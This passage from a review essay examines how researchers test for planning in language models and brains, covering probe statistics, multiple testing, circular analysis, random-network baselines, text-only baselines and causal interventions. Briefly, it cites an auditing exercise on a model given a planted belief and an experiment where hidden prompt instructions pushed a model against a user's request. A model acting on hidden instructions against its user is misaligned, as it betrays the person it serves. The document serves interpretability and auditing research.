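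Suppose *book* is the right answer for one of 20 models, and the tool mentions it 90% of the time for that model and 40% of the time for each of the others. A mention of *book* is then correct only 0.9 / (0.9 + 19 × 0.4) = 11% of the time. For a word with a false-alarm rate of 1% instead of 40%, the figure would be 83%.

Checking whether a tool repeats its answer helps only partly. Bauer and colleagues asked an oracle for a secret word ten times and kept only answers that at least eight samples agreed on. This left 19% of cases, but 94% of those answers were correct, compared with 47% without the filter. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims were more likely to be true if they recurred at neighbouring tokens. But a tool can repeat the same guess whatever state it gets. When Jakkli and colleagues asked an oracle to predict the answers to arithmetic problems, it gave 10 and 12 for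 every problem, including one whose answer was −8,369. A repeated answer is therefore more convincing if it disappears when the tool gets a state from another prompt.

### The rabbit in the couplet

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied their tool to a planned rhyme by giving Claude Opus 4.6 the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The tool's description of the model's state at the line break repeatedly mentioned a rabbit, and the model then ended the next line with *rabbit*. But a language model that recovered only *carrot* and *grab it* from the state could also guess the rabbit. The description also quoted a nonexistent introduction to the poem. The researchers acknowledge that a language model with the full input would probably do well on their general tests of the tool. Those tests therefore do not show that the tool finds more than can be inferred from the text.

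They tested whether the model had planned *rabbit* by editing the description. They changed *rabbit* to *mouse*, *habit* to *house* and *carrots* to *cheese*, converted both versions back into hidden states, and added the difference to the model's state at the line break. About half the time, this changed the ending, usually to *mouse* or *house*. But as the researchers point out, adding a vector built from the word *mouse* may simply make *mouse* more likely. That would happen even if the original state held no plan for *rabbit*.

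Another of their experiments avoids this problem. A user asked for an odd number, but hidden instructions rewarded even ones, and the model usually gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made the model choose odd numbers much more often, although the edit did not name any number.

The tool's own knowledge is harder to exclude when the tool starts as a copy of the model under study. In an auditing exercise, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined a model that had learned about a fictional Oxford study from planted documents. Their tool sometimes named the study, even on unrelated prompts. Its additional training had not included those documents, but the tool had started with the model's weights and therefore with some knowledge of the study. The source of the answer hardly matters to an auditor who wants to uncover the secret, but it does matter to a claim that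 the model was representing the study at that particular token.

Li and colleagues suggest using inputs to which the model under study and the tool's own model respond differently. For couplets, a researcher could build the tool from one model and fine-tune a copy of that model to end certain second lines with *light* where the original would write *night*. Both models would get the same first line. If the tool reported *light* from the fine-tuned model's state at the line break and *night* from the original's, neither the prompt nor the tool's own preference could explain the difference.

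## How do small samples and repeated searching produce false plans?

A decoder can beat chance on held-out data by luck, even when there is no confound and nothing in the recording to decode. This is more likely when researchers use few trials or try many versions of an analysis.

Overfitting is easy when a recording has more features than trials. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009) point out in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* that a linear decoder with 100 features can separate 100 trials perfectly even if all the activity is noise. The decoder's accuracy at a two-way choice then averages 50% on held-out trials, but it can be well above that in a single test on a few trials.

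### How many of 40 trials must be right?

A decoder that guesses between left and right has a probability of 1/2 of being correct on each trial. Over 40 trials, the probability that it gets at least k right is

P(X ≥ k) = Σ C(40, i) / 2⁴⁰, with i running from k to 40,

where C(40, i) is the number of ways to choose i trials out of 40. This gives 7.7% for 25 correct trials and 4.0% for 26. To beat chance at the 5% level, the decoder therefore needs 26 correct trials, or 65%.

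Combrisson and Jerbi (2015), in *Exceeding chance level by chance*, give a threshold of 25 correct out of 40 trials, or 62.5%. Their software returns the smallest count that a guessing decoder has at least a 95% chance of not exceeding. A decoder's score must be above this count to be significant, but their table presents the count as the minimum needed, so a reader could wrongly accept 25. *A high-precision synchronization and centroid-based framework for single-trial decoding* (2026) avoids the ambiguity by calculating the smallest significant count directly. With 200 trials, that count is 113, or 56.5%.

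To show how high decoding accuracy can get by chance, Combrisson and Jerbi generated 100 sets of random noise, split each into two arbitrary classes and ran ten-fold cross-validation. With small samples, accuracy reached 70% on some sets. Changing the type of decoder or the number of folds made little difference. Repeating the cross-validation 20 times with new splits didn't help much either, because new splits reuse the same trials and add no observations.

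The calculation above also assumes that the 40 predictions are independent, but in cross-validation the decoders share most of their training trials. A permutation test avoids this assumption. Researchers shuffle the labels, repeat the whole analysis, and do this many times:

p = (1 + number of shuffles at least as accurate as the real data) / (1 + number of shuffles).

If the real accuracy is higher than the accuracy in all 99 shuffles, p is 0.01. Combrisson and Jerbi found that permutation tests gave slightly stricter thresholds than the formula, mainly for small samples.

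### 320 chances to find a plan

Researchers rarely train just one decoder. Someone looking for a plan in a language model with 32 layers, at ten token positions, trains 320 probes. If no hidden state contains any signal, a test at the 5% level will still produce about 320 × 0.05 = 16 "significant" results. With 40 test prompts and independent results, there is also a 64% chance that at least one probe gets 29 or more right by chance, an accuracy of at least 72.5%.

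In practice the results are not independent, because each layer adds to the vector from the layer below. Neighbouring layers therefore have similar hidden states, and a lucky result at layer 17 will often recur at layers 16 and 18. There are still 16 false results on average, but they tend to cluster, so one dataset may have none and another 50. A chance cluster of accurate probes in the middle layers can make it look as if the model stores its plan there.

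The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 320 tests, a probe would need 32 correct answers out of 40, or 80%. This is stricter than necessary when the tests overlap. Alternatively, researchers can repeatedly shuffle the labels, retrain all 320 probes and record only the highest accuracy each time. If the real maximum is higher than 95% of the shuffled maxima, the search has probably found something. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems, still lists multiple-testing methods for screening thousands of neurons among the tools statisticians could develop for research on model internals.

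### Choosing and testing on the same data

Even if the best probe passes such a test, its measured accuracy is probably too high, because the search favoured probes that did well on those prompts by chance. When researchers use the same data to select what to analyse and to measure the result, Kriegeskorte and colleagues call it circular analysis, or "double dipping".

Researchers demonstrated the problem with fMRI recordings of people looking at pictures of objects and judging either whether the object was animate or whether it was pleasant. They first used all the data to select voxels (small cubes of brain tissue) that responded differently in any two conditions. They split the data only afterward, training a decoder on the odd runs and testing it on the even ones. The decoder identified both the kind of object and the task with over 90% accuracy. But when they replaced the recordings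 with random numbers, the same analysis did equally well.

The analysis split the data only after selecting voxels, so it picked those that happened to behave consistently across all the runs, including the test runs. When Kriegeskorte and colleagues selected voxels without the test data, accuracy on random numbers fell to chance. On the real recordings, accuracy in decoding the kind of object fell to about 75%, which was still significant, though the original result had been exaggerated. Accuracy in decoding the task fell to chance, which meant that the original finding was false.

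Of 134 fMRI papers that five leading journals published in 2008, 57 contained at least one circular analysis. Kriegeskorte and colleagues do not think all 57 reached wrong conclusions, since the bias may be small or affect only a side result. Researchers can also introduce the bias without noticing. *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings*, in which researchers audit their own field, describes how people alternate for months between looking at graphs and running tests, until they no longer know which came first.

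### How nested cross-validation works

Kunz and colleagues faced this problem when they decoded the seven words. They wanted to use half a second of activity from each trial, but the best half-second varied. When T16 tried to speak, her neural activity peaked two to four seconds after the go cue, and during inner speech it peaked much earlier. Choosing the window with the highest accuracy and reporting that accuracy would have been circular. Kunz and colleagues used nested cross-validation instead. With 140 trials, for example, it works like this:

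1. Divide the trials into ten parts of 14 and set one part aside.
2. Divide the other 126 trials into ten smaller parts. For each possible start time, run an ordinary cross-validation on these trials only.
3. Choose the start time with the highest accuracy.
4. Train a decoder on the 126 trials with that start time, and test it on the 14 trials from step 1.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 until each of the ten parts has served as the test set, then combine the results for all 140 trials.

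The chosen start time can differ between rounds, so the final accuracy describes the whole procedure, including the choice of window, rather than any one window. A window can still score best in step 3 by chance, but that advantage doesn't carry over to the 14 trials that weren't used to choose it.

Nesting doesn't correct for the number of results that researchers report. The four participants had 16 arrays in total, and with seven conditions there were up to 112 accuracies to test. Kunz and colleagues called an accuracy significant if its 95% confidence interval lay entirely above chance, so luck alone could produce up to about three significant results. This matters for weak results, such as those from T15's array in the primary motor cortex, but not for an accuracy of 72.6% where chance is 14.3%.

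The same procedure works for a probe, with layers and token positions in place of start times. It is often simpler to choose the layer and position on one set of prompts and report the accuracy on a new set, because a researcher can usually write more prompts, while neuroscientists may be unable to record more trials from a patient.

### Ten tokens are not ten trials

More data help only if they add new information. *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* (Lazic, 2010) describes the mistake of treating related observations as independent. In one issue of *Nature Neuroscience*, 12% of the papers made this mistake, and another 36% may have.

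It is easy to mistake token positions in the same prompt for independent samples. Suppose a researcher tests a probe at ten positions in each of 40 prompts, and it is right in 230 of 400 cases, or 57.5%. If the 400 predictions were independent, the probability of doing this well by guessing would be about 0.2%. But hidden states within a prompt have a lot in common. If the probe is either right at all ten positions in a prompt or wrong at all ten, the researcher has only 40 independent results, 23 of them correct, and the probability of doing this well by guessing is 21%.

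Most cases lie between these extremes. If each prompt supplies m predictions, and the correlation between any two of them is ρ, then n predictions are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With n = 400, m = 10 and ρ = 0.5, that is 73.

The remedy is to treat the prompt as the unit of analysis. Researchers can calculate a confidence interval by repeatedly drawing whole prompts at random, with replacement, and recomputing the accuracy each time. In a permutation test, they should shuffle outcomes between prompts and give all ten states from a prompt the same new label. When prompts from one template nearly always lead to the same outcome, the unit should be the template. If the model refuses two templates and answers two others, the result can't be significant, however many prompts each template has. There are only three ways to divide four templates into two pairs, so p can't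 be lower than 1/3.

Neighbouring trials in a brain recording are related too, because they share slow drift and sometimes the effects of earlier choices, so the independent unit is a run or a block. In the EEG study with 40 kinds of object, shuffling the labels of individual trials would reduce accuracy to about 2.5%, making the original 82.9% seem overwhelmingly significant. But each participant saw each kind of object in only one block, so shuffling the labels of whole blocks would merely rename the objects. A decoder trained on one participant would remain just as accurate, and the test would correctly provide no evidence that it had decoded what the person saw.

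### From a dead salmon to a random network

In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an fMRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. They found active voxels in the fish when they didn't correct for multiple tests, and none when they did.

The dead-fish study argued that researchers should correct for multiple tests, but people often cite it as proof that fMRI is unreliable. In *Go Figure*, Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) blame the misunderstanding on the study's only picture, which showed the result before correction. They scanned another dead fish and got the same results as the original study, both before and after correction. They also recommend showing the weaker results around a significant cluster. A false cluster can survive correction, but a noisy background would make it look suspicious. For probes, this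 would mean publishing all 320 accuracies, not just the best one.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies the idea to language models. The researchers gave 300 sentences from film reviews to a version of BERT, an early language model, with random weights. Although this network had learned nothing, many of its principal components correlated, at the uncorrected 5% level, with whether a review was positive. A simple probe also predicted whether a review was positive better than chance in cross-validation.

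The correlations resemble the salmon's active voxels, and according to the paper, a correction should remove them. The probe's success, however, is real. The scan of the salmon contained no information about the photographs, but a random network does pass on information about its input. It turns *wonderful* and *terrible* into different vectors, and a probe can learn from examples which vectors belong to positive reviews. This does not show that the network had worked out the reviewer's opinion.

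### What a random network can and cannot show

The paper therefore compares probes on a trained model with probes on 100 random versions of it. On 1,000 film reviews, every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but no layer was significantly better than the random networks. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were significantly better. A third test used probes on Pythia-160m, a small language model, to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. For this test, the researchers kept the trained token vectors and randomized only the layers above them. The token vectors alone explained about 45% of the variance. This fell to about 38% after the random layers, while the trained layers slightly improved on them and were clearly better by the end.

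Even if a probe does no better on a trained model than on a random one, the trained model may still contain the information, because the comparison measures what training adds. According to the paper, much of the information about parts of speech is already in the token vectors and survives the random layers. If the probe does better on the trained model, training has added something the probe can use, but that could be a better representation of the topic rather than a plan.

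*Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026), which compares language models with brain recordings, calls random models "a matched reference, not a permutation null". In a permutation test, the shuffled data are what researchers would expect if the labels had nothing to do with the activity. A trained network differs from random ones in countless ways, so a low p-value shows only that at least one of these differences helps the probe. The two comparisons answer different questions:

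| Comparison | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| outcomes shuffled between prompts | whether the probe beats what the same search finds by luck |
| all weights random | whether training adds anything to what an untrained network passes on |
| trained token vectors, random layers | whether the trained layers add anything to the individual words |
| partly trained model | whether the information appeared later in training |

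A random network writes gibberish and has no rhyme to plan, so a probe on it would have to predict what the trained model writes. If the probe can predict *night* from the random network's state at the line break, it must be using *fright* or other words in the prompt, since that network never planned anything. Control tasks, which give words random labels, show how easily a probe memorizes such pairs, and the random network shows how well those pairs let it predict the trained model's rhymes.

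Methods that don't use labels can also give misleading results on random networks. Sparse autoencoders split hidden states into features, which another language model then often describes in words. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* that, in many settings, features from random networks scored about as well on interpretability as features from trained ones. A reply in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update* reports that other researchers accept the result but attribute part of it to the automatic method of describing features. If so, the scores are a poor measure, but the features of trained models could still be meaningful. Heap and colleagues conclude that the scores are useful but insufficient.

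### When several explanations fit

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that better statistics of this kind are only a start, because several incompatible explanations can fit a network equally well. In the paper's small example, two parts of a network, A and B, each copy the same input, which is either 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either part is 1. If a researcher disables B, the output is still correct, so A seems to produce it. If the researcher disables A instead, B seems to produce it. Both explanations fit perfectly and are equally simple, so neither more data of the same kind nor a preference for simplicity can decide between them.

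A different intervention can distinguish between these explanations. If the researcher sets A to 1 when the input is 0, the output becomes 1, which can't happen if only B matters. The same test on B rules out the explanation that only A matters. The remaining explanation is that either part can produce the output on its own.

A model writing a couplet might store *night* at the line break and also be able to find a rhyme for *fright* at the end of the line, which would give it a backup if the stored word were removed. Brains have such backups too. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment on a motor area of the mouse brain where activity on both sides predicts the coming movement. When researchers briefly silenced one side during the delay before the movement, its preparatory activity quickly recovered, but when they silenced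 both, it did not recover before the delay ended. Silencing only the left side could have wrongly suggested that the left side did not matter.

The proposal in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is to treat an explanation as a simplified model that researchers estimate from data. They first state which questions it should answer, which forms it may take and how they will measure errors. Each explanation e then has an average error

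L(e) = average over questions q of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q),

where D measures how far apart the two answers are. For a probe, the questions are about the outcome that goes with each hidden state, the allowed forms are linear formulas, and the errors are wrong predictions. For a causal explanation, the questions also include what would happen if someone changed part of the network. If only one explanation has the lowest error, the data can identify it. If several do, researchers should report all of them, along with the uncertainty from having limited data.

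One objection is that researchers could choose the questions that suit their favourite explanation. The paper accepts this and requires only that they state their choice, which makes bias easier to spot but doesn't prevent it. Others would judge explanations by whether they are useful in practice. The reply is that such a test can also succeed by luck if it has no baseline.

The paper exempts exploratory work, which is meant to find hypotheses rather than test them. This is reasonable for a search through 320 probes, provided that any resulting hypothesis is tested on new prompts. *Position* (2026), a paper on studying how models change during training, adds that a good explanation lets researchers predict where a model will handle new material, where it will fail and what changes to the model would alter the result. A researcher who finds an apparent plan at layer 17 could write down the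 expected accuracy for couplets with unfamiliar rhymes, and then test only that layer.

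## Does a model's state reveal more about its future output than the prompt does?

A language model's hidden state can't hold any information that the input lacks, but it can still make the future easier to predict, because the model has already done some of the work. To find out whether it does, researchers have to compare a probe on the state with a predictor of similar power that gets only the text:

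gain = accuracy from the state − accuracy from the text.

Suppose a model answers questions such as "Is 37 + 48 even?", and odd and even numbers are equally common. A simple predictor that scores each digit in the prompt and adds up the scores can be right at most 75% of the time, because it can't express the rule that two odd numbers add up to an even one. If an equally simple probe on the model's state before it answers is right 98% of the time, the model has already done most of the calculation.

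A probe's gain over the prompt depends on how the researcher turns the prompt into numbers. Word counts are easy to beat, but an embedding from another language model is harder because that model has already processed the text. Although no single baseline is correct, a researcher needs one to tell whether the probe predicts the output better than the prompt does.

### Predicting a whole answer from the prompt

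*Emergent Response Planning in LLM* (Dong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) trained small neural networks to predict six properties of a model's answer from its hidden states at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The properties were the answer's length, the number of steps in a maths solution, the animal in a story, the option the model would choose after explaining its reasoning, whether its answer to a difficult question would be correct, and whether the model would rightly accept or reject a statement. The main experiments covered eight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

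The predicted lengths and step counts correlated with the real ones, and the probes beat chance on the other four properties. The probes also worked, though less accurately, when trained on one collection of maths problems or stories and tested on another. Dong and colleagues concluded that models plan at least part of their answer as soon as they have processed the prompt.

The researchers compared the probes with chance and, for length, with the models' own estimates, but not with a predictor given only the prompt text. Such a predictor could probably do well on several of these properties. For example, longer maths problems tend to need more steps. This is likely to hold in both collections, so a probe that succeeds on the second may still be relying on problem length. The models' own estimates can't replace the missing baseline, because a model that is poor at counting tokens may misjudge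 the length of its response even when the prompt makes it obvious.

Dong and colleagues also argue that the models must have computed the information, because it builds up through the layers instead of coming from the initial token vectors. But the last token of a chat prompt is normally a fixed formatting marker, so its initial vector contains nothing about the question. The probe's accuracy would have to rise as attention brought in the words of the prompt, even if the state held nothing else.

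When they applied the probes during the answer, accuracy fell in the middle and recovered towards the end. They suggest that models start with an overview, then concentrate on individual words, and later return to the overall plan. However, they had trained these probes at the end of the prompt, which could also explain the drop. Elsayed and colleagues warned, in the case of reaching movements, that a decoder trained on one stage can fail on another because the activity has moved into different dimensions.

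Hanna and Ameisen repeated the animal experiment and then tested whether the state affected the story. They gave models the first sentence of 1,000 children's stories, asked for a second sentence that introduced an animal, and kept the stories with the four most common animals. Probes on Llama-3-8B did about as well as before, with an F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, of 0.6 to 0.7 in every layer but the first. Probes on two of the Qwen3 models came close to 0.6, and those on the rest stayed below 0.5.

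They then paired prompts that led to different animals, such as a fox and an owl. At the last token of the fox prompt, they replaced the states in all layers with those from the owl prompt. If the model had stored its choice there, this should have made it write about an owl. It did so in fewer than 10% of cases in every model they tested, and in more than 70% of cases the animal did not change.

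This is strong evidence that the last state alone does not fix the animal. The test doesn't measure how well the text predicts the animal, so it is not an input-only baseline. It also can't rule out a choice stored at several positions, because the rest of the fox prompt stayed in place. A simple explanation for both results is that the opening sentence makes some animals more likely, the probe picks up traces of that sentence, and the model chooses an animal when it needs one. One of the stories continued with "a small, curious fox" that darted into a garage. As Hanna and Ameisen point out, many other animals could be small and curious, so these words show no sign of preparation for a fox.

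### The path the model rejects

Sion directly compared states with text, using puzzles in which a model chose between two paths. Each prompt listed the links between named places and the rewards at the end, and the model answered with a single letter, A or B. Sion wanted to know whether the state just before the answer contained the path the model was about to reject, because a model that had considered both options might represent both.

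The original target was the last place on the rejected path. But in all 300 pilot puzzles, this was also the place with the smallest reward in the prompt, so a program could find it without following any links. Before recording any hidden states, Sion changed the target to the second place on the rejected path. Three candidate models then did little better than guessing at solving the puzzles, but Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, solved all 60 easy ones and 48 of 60 harder ones.

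The probe had to pick the right place from six names. It gave each name c the score

s(c) = zᵀ U Vᵀ e(c),

where z is the hidden state, e(c) is a vector for the name, and U and V are tables of learned weights. Puzzles came in pairs with different rejected paths, and a pair counted only if the probe got both right. Independent guesses would succeed in 1/36 of pairs, or 0.028. Sion fixed the probe and the criterion for success in advance and ran the test once, on 293 pairs. The probe scored 0.020. A baseline that used seven features of the text and the model's choice scored 0.195.

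This baseline uses the model's choice, which is part of its output, as well as the prompt. The choice reveals which path the model rejected, so a baseline with only the prompt might have scored lower. The probe would still have been no better than guessing. It did beat a prompt-only baseline, an average of the prompt's token vectors, but only because that baseline got no pairs right.

Sion traced the problem to the name vectors e(c), which came from the model's input table and carried no context. With these vectors, the probe could not reliably identify even places that the prompt directly linked to the chosen action. The states were informative, since other probes could read the model's choice from them almost perfectly.

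An improved probe used the hidden state from the point where the model had read each name, and it got about 69% of pairs right. But each puzzle had only two places at the second step, one on each path, so knowing the chosen place was enough to identify the rejected one. A decoder that identified the chosen place and then named the other got about 82% right. Even perfect accuracy on this task therefore couldn't have shown that the model represented the rejected path.

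### Matched puzzles and a wrong chance level

To prevent this, Sion added a fork to the rejected path. One branch led to a reward and the other to a dead end of equal length. In a second, matched puzzle, the reward was on the other branch. This changed the right answer to "Which branch leads to the reward?" but not the correct choice, the chosen path or the list of names.

The lines that differed came late in the prompt, after the names that the probe used. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the hidden states at those names were the same in both puzzles. Suppose the branches start at K and M. A decoder that used only those states and the model's choice would have to give the same answer, K or M, in both puzzles. It would be right in only one of them, so its accuracy could not exceed 0.5. To do better, a probe would have to use information in the state just before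 the answer.

Sion also set a minimum level of sensitivity, requiring the probe to recognise the first place on the chosen path in 80% of cases. In the first attempt it did so in only 40%, so its score of 0.479 on the rejected path meant little. With more training puzzles and a different layer, it reached 88.6%, choosing from twelve names. It also identified the right branch of the chosen path with an accuracy of 0.756. On the rejected path its accuracy was 0.521, which was not reliably above chance (p = 0.18).

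Sion's original plan for judging this result used the wrong chance level. He would have compared the fraction of pairs in which the probe was right about both puzzles with 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which is correct only if the two answers are independent. Suppose a probe always gives different answers to the two puzzles but contains no information about which answer belongs to which puzzle. It answers either K and M or M and K, so it is right about both puzzles half the time. In simulations of this case, the planned test reported a discovery every time.

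Before recording the data, Sion changed the test to score each puzzle separately against 0.5. A probe that always gives different answers to the two puzzles is right about both or about neither, so without real information it averages 0.5. The new test also treated each family of related puzzles as one unit. It calculated how far each family's accuracy was from 0.5, then randomly flipped the signs of these differences to see how often chance would produce an average as high as the real one. In simulations with no signal, it gave false positives 2.2% to 2.5% of the time, as intended.

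Gemma may still have represented the rejected path despite the score of 0.521. The 95% interval, from 0.480 to 0.557, is consistent with a small effect. Sion estimated that a new test with 600 families would have only about a 35% chance of detecting an advantage of 0.02. The probe also used one formula at one layer and one position, so the information could have been elsewhere or in another form. Gemma might have solved the puzzles by working backwards from the rewards, without keeping the names of the places it passed.

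The result was more positive when the lines that differed came before the names in the prompt. The probe then reached 0.703 on the rejected path, while decoders without the individual pre-answer state reached at most 0.517. Sion ran this comparison only after the planned analyses, so it suggests a hypothesis to test on new puzzles.

A path that the model rejects is not its plan, so even a firm negative result for that path would be little evidence about the path the model takes. In 26 families where the states at the names were also identical for the chosen path, the probe scored 0.712 on that path. This hints that the state before the answer contains more about the chosen path than about the rejected one, but Sion selected these families afterwards and the two conditions were not fully comparable.

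### Other paths, moves and memories

*Internal Planning in Language Models* reports clearer signs that a model's states carry information about alternatives it doesn't use. Small transformers learned to find a path through a network that contained two correct paths and a decoy. The paths shared no places between start and goal. When a model had taken one correct path, a compressed code of its earlier states shared more information with the other correct path than with the decoy. With ordinary training, it shared 7.6 times as much for short paths and 1.45 times as much for long ones.

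The decoy controls well for elimination, because knowing the chosen path rules out that path's places equally for the decoy and the alternative. But the decoy and the alternative also differ in the text, where only the alternative's links lead to the goal. The code also covered early layers, where the states are still close to the words. A code built from the token vectors alone might produce a similar ratio, and the main analysis doesn't include that comparison.

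The same problem affects the measurements of how far ahead the models planned. On short paths, the code contained more information about the second place after the start than about the first. This could be because the models worked backwards from the goal, but the second place is also easier to predict from the text, because the prompt lists it right next to the goal.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for plans of up to ten moves. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, cross a grid with walls, and showed it the whole grid in the prompt. Their probe used three hidden states from before the model began to reason and predicted all ten moves at once. It got the first move right in 41.5% of cases and all of the first five in 7.3%. Random guessing among four directions would score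 25% and about 0.1% (0.25⁵).

The second comparison may make the probe look better than it is, because moves in a grid are not independent. Suppose the four directions are equally common as first moves and the agent repeats its last move 80% of the time. A predictor that always predicts five moves to the right would then be correct in 0.25 × 0.8⁴ = 10% of cases, without any information about the grid. Information about the goal's rough direction would improve its accuracy further.

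Arghal and colleagues checked whether the probe was solving the maze itself. They found that a larger probe was not consistently better, which makes this less likely, but they didn't test how well a probe of the same size could do with only the grid. After the model had reasoned, the probe's accuracy on the first move rose to 66.5%. By then, the input included the written reasoning, which may have contained the move. The model gave its next move a probability close to 1 at that point, so the text must have been enough for a sufficiently good predictor to identify the move.

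*Memory Control Signals Emerge Before Action in Long Horizon Agents* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) compares probes of a model's hidden states with a baseline that uses only visible information. At each step of a long task, the probes predicted whether an agent should compress its history and whether it needed to recall something no longer in view. Probes of Qwen3.5-9B's hidden states had an AUC of 0.831 for compression and 0.765 for recall, where 0.5 is chance. The baseline, which used the length of the history, the number of turns and the type of tool, had an AUC of 0.758 for compression and 0.549 for recall. These visible features therefore explain most of the compression result but little of the recall result.

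Predictors that used the history's text scored at most 0.616, but they received only the recent part, while the model had read all of it. In another experiment, the model also received a shortened history, and predictors that used its states still scored 0.776 and 0.761. Wang and colleagues did not design the two experiments as a matched comparison, but the results suggest that the longer input was not the only reason the states gave better predictions.

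It is less clear whether the probes detected what the agent was about to do. Another language model had labelled the steps at which compression or recall was needed, so the probes learned to predict those labels rather than the agent's next action. In the finished system, Qwen processes the history, while a different model can carry out the task. A signal that works in this arrangement is more likely to reflect the state of the task than a plan inside the model carrying it out.

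### What is left after reading the story?

*Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) makes the most complete comparison with text. Four models each wrote 500 stories from the same prompt, "Write a long story", so a model's input differed only in the story so far. Another language model marked the main events, about twelve per story. It labelled each one as a change within a character, between characters or in the outside world, with more than one label allowed. At the end of each event, a linear probe predicted the labels of the next event, the one after that, and so on.

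The text-only predictors received the story up to the same character. A separate model turned this text into an embedding, either all at once or by averaging the embeddings of its parts, and a linear probe predicted the same targets from that embedding. Each story appeared in only one of the training, validation and test sets.

In all four models, the hidden states predicted event types better than the types' overall frequencies did for at least the next four events. But they reliably beat both text predictors only for the next event. The comparison uses average precision, which is higher when a predictor ranks true cases above false ones. For the next event, the states beat the frequencies by 0.190 to 0.282 and the better text predictor by only 0.041 to 0.090. Text alone therefore accounted for 57% to 81% of the apparent lookahead to that event, depending on the model.

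The hidden states' remaining advantage probably extends beyond predicting the next word, because neighbouring events were 344 characters apart on average. But it could still depend on the choice of text embedding. For three of the models, an embedding of only the recent text did better than the two main text predictors, though still worse than the hidden states.

| Study | What the probe predicted | Baseline | Advantage over the baseline |
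|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | properties of the whole answer | chance; no text-only baseline | unknown for text |
| Sion, first test | a place on the rejected path | text features and the model's choice | none (0.020 against 0.195) |
| Sion, matched puzzles | the right branch of the rejected path | a limit of 0.5 for decoders without the final state | 0.021, not reliable |
| *Internal Planning in Language Models* | another correct path | a decoy path; no text-only baseline | unknown for text |
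| Arghal and colleagues | the next ten moves | random guessing; no text-only baseline | unknown for text |
| Wang and colleagues | the need to compress or recall | length, turns and tool type | 0.073 for compression, 0.216 for recall |
| Jung and colleagues | types of coming events | embeddings of the same text | 0.041–0.090 for the next event, nothing reliable later |

### Is easier access a sign of planning?

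One could object that the text-only baseline sets the wrong standard. All the visual information the brain gets about a face passes through the eye, but the brain still has to turn that pattern of light into a form it can use. Similarly, Sion accepts that a state adds no information to the prompt and wants to know how the model organises the information already there. Jung and colleagues likewise interpret their result as a sign that hidden states make the next event easier for a simple probe to decode.

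I find no fault in this as an account of computation, but it doesn't tell us what the computation is for.

Under the breadcrumbs hypothesis of Wu and colleagues, a model's representation of an argument between two characters could help it choose its next word. The same representation could also let the probe predict the next event better than the text alone would allow, even if the model is not preparing for that event.

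Information that is easier to read from a model's state also doesn't necessarily influence its output. Gemma's states gave the best predictions in the story experiment, but Jung and colleagues couldn't reliably steer Gemma along the probe's direction for changes between characters. At high strengths, steering in either direction made such events rarer, and the writing often broke down. The same method worked as intended in OLMo, another of the four models. At one strength, steering raised the share of these events by 17 percentage points in one direction and lowered it by 24 in the other.

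A stricter baseline would use a second language model of similar ability. Both models would read the same first line of a couplet, and researchers would train the same kind of probe on each model's states to predict the word that the first model goes on to write. Both probes could learn the first model's habits from the training examples, and both would have access to a capable model's processing of the prompt. If the two probes did equally well, the signal would reflect what any capable model could predict after *fright*. If the first model's states predicted the word in 70% of cases and the second model's in only 55%, it would be much harder to attribute the difference to the prompt.

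## Does changing the supposed plan change what comes next?

A probe can beat every text-only baseline by reading a state that the model never uses. To find out whether the model uses a state, researchers have to change it and see what happens to the output. Neuroscientists have long done this by stimulating or silencing parts of the brain, and their results show how easy such experiments are to misread.

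### Disturbing a prepared movement

Disrupting premotor cortex removes the faster reaction that monkeys gain when a delay gives them time to prepare a reach. Lara and colleagues credit this finding to *Delay of movement caused by disruption of cortical preparatory activity* (Churchland and Shenoy, 2007), in which researchers stimulated the area during that preparation.

Suppose a monkey takes 250 milliseconds to start a reach after a delay and 300 without one. If stimulation late in the delay destroys the preparation, the monkey has to prepare again, and its reaction time should rise to about 300. But its reaction time would also rise if the stimulation startled it. Stimulating on trials without a delay can separate these explanations. A startled monkey might then take 350 milliseconds, but loss of preparation can't slow the monkey on these trials because it hasn't prepared anything yet.

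A late reach to the right target shows that the activity affects when the monkey moves, but not that it determines where. *Microstimulation of macaque area LIP affects decision-making in a motion discrimination task* (Hanks, Ditterich and Shadlen, 2006) comes closer to testing the choice itself. Monkeys judged which way a pattern was moving and answered with an eye movement. The researchers looked for clusters of parietal neurons that responded to the same part of the visual field and stayed active while the monkey remembered a location. Stimulating a cluster shifted the monkeys' choices towards that part of the field. A startle would not favour one direction, so this is better evidence that the activity influences the choice. But stimulation only changed how often the monkeys chose that direction, which fits a bias towards one choice better than a commitment to it.

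Researchers can also make a plan obsolete by moving the target. In *Neural dynamics of reaching following incorrect or absent motor preparation* (2014), the target moved in a small percentage of delayed trials, so the monkey had prepared the wrong reach. Its neural activity then bypassed the state that normally holds a reach ready during a delay. A movement therefore doesn't require that state, even if the state helps when there is time for it.

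An intervention can also take effect later than expected. In *Causal Role of Motor Preparation during Error-Driven Learning*, Vyas, O'Shea and colleagues (2020) used stimulation to disrupt preparatory activity while subjects adapted their movements to altered visual feedback. This affected later trials but not the stimulated ones, probably because it reduced how much the subjects learned from their errors. Measuring only the stimulated trials would have suggested that the preparatory activity had no effect.

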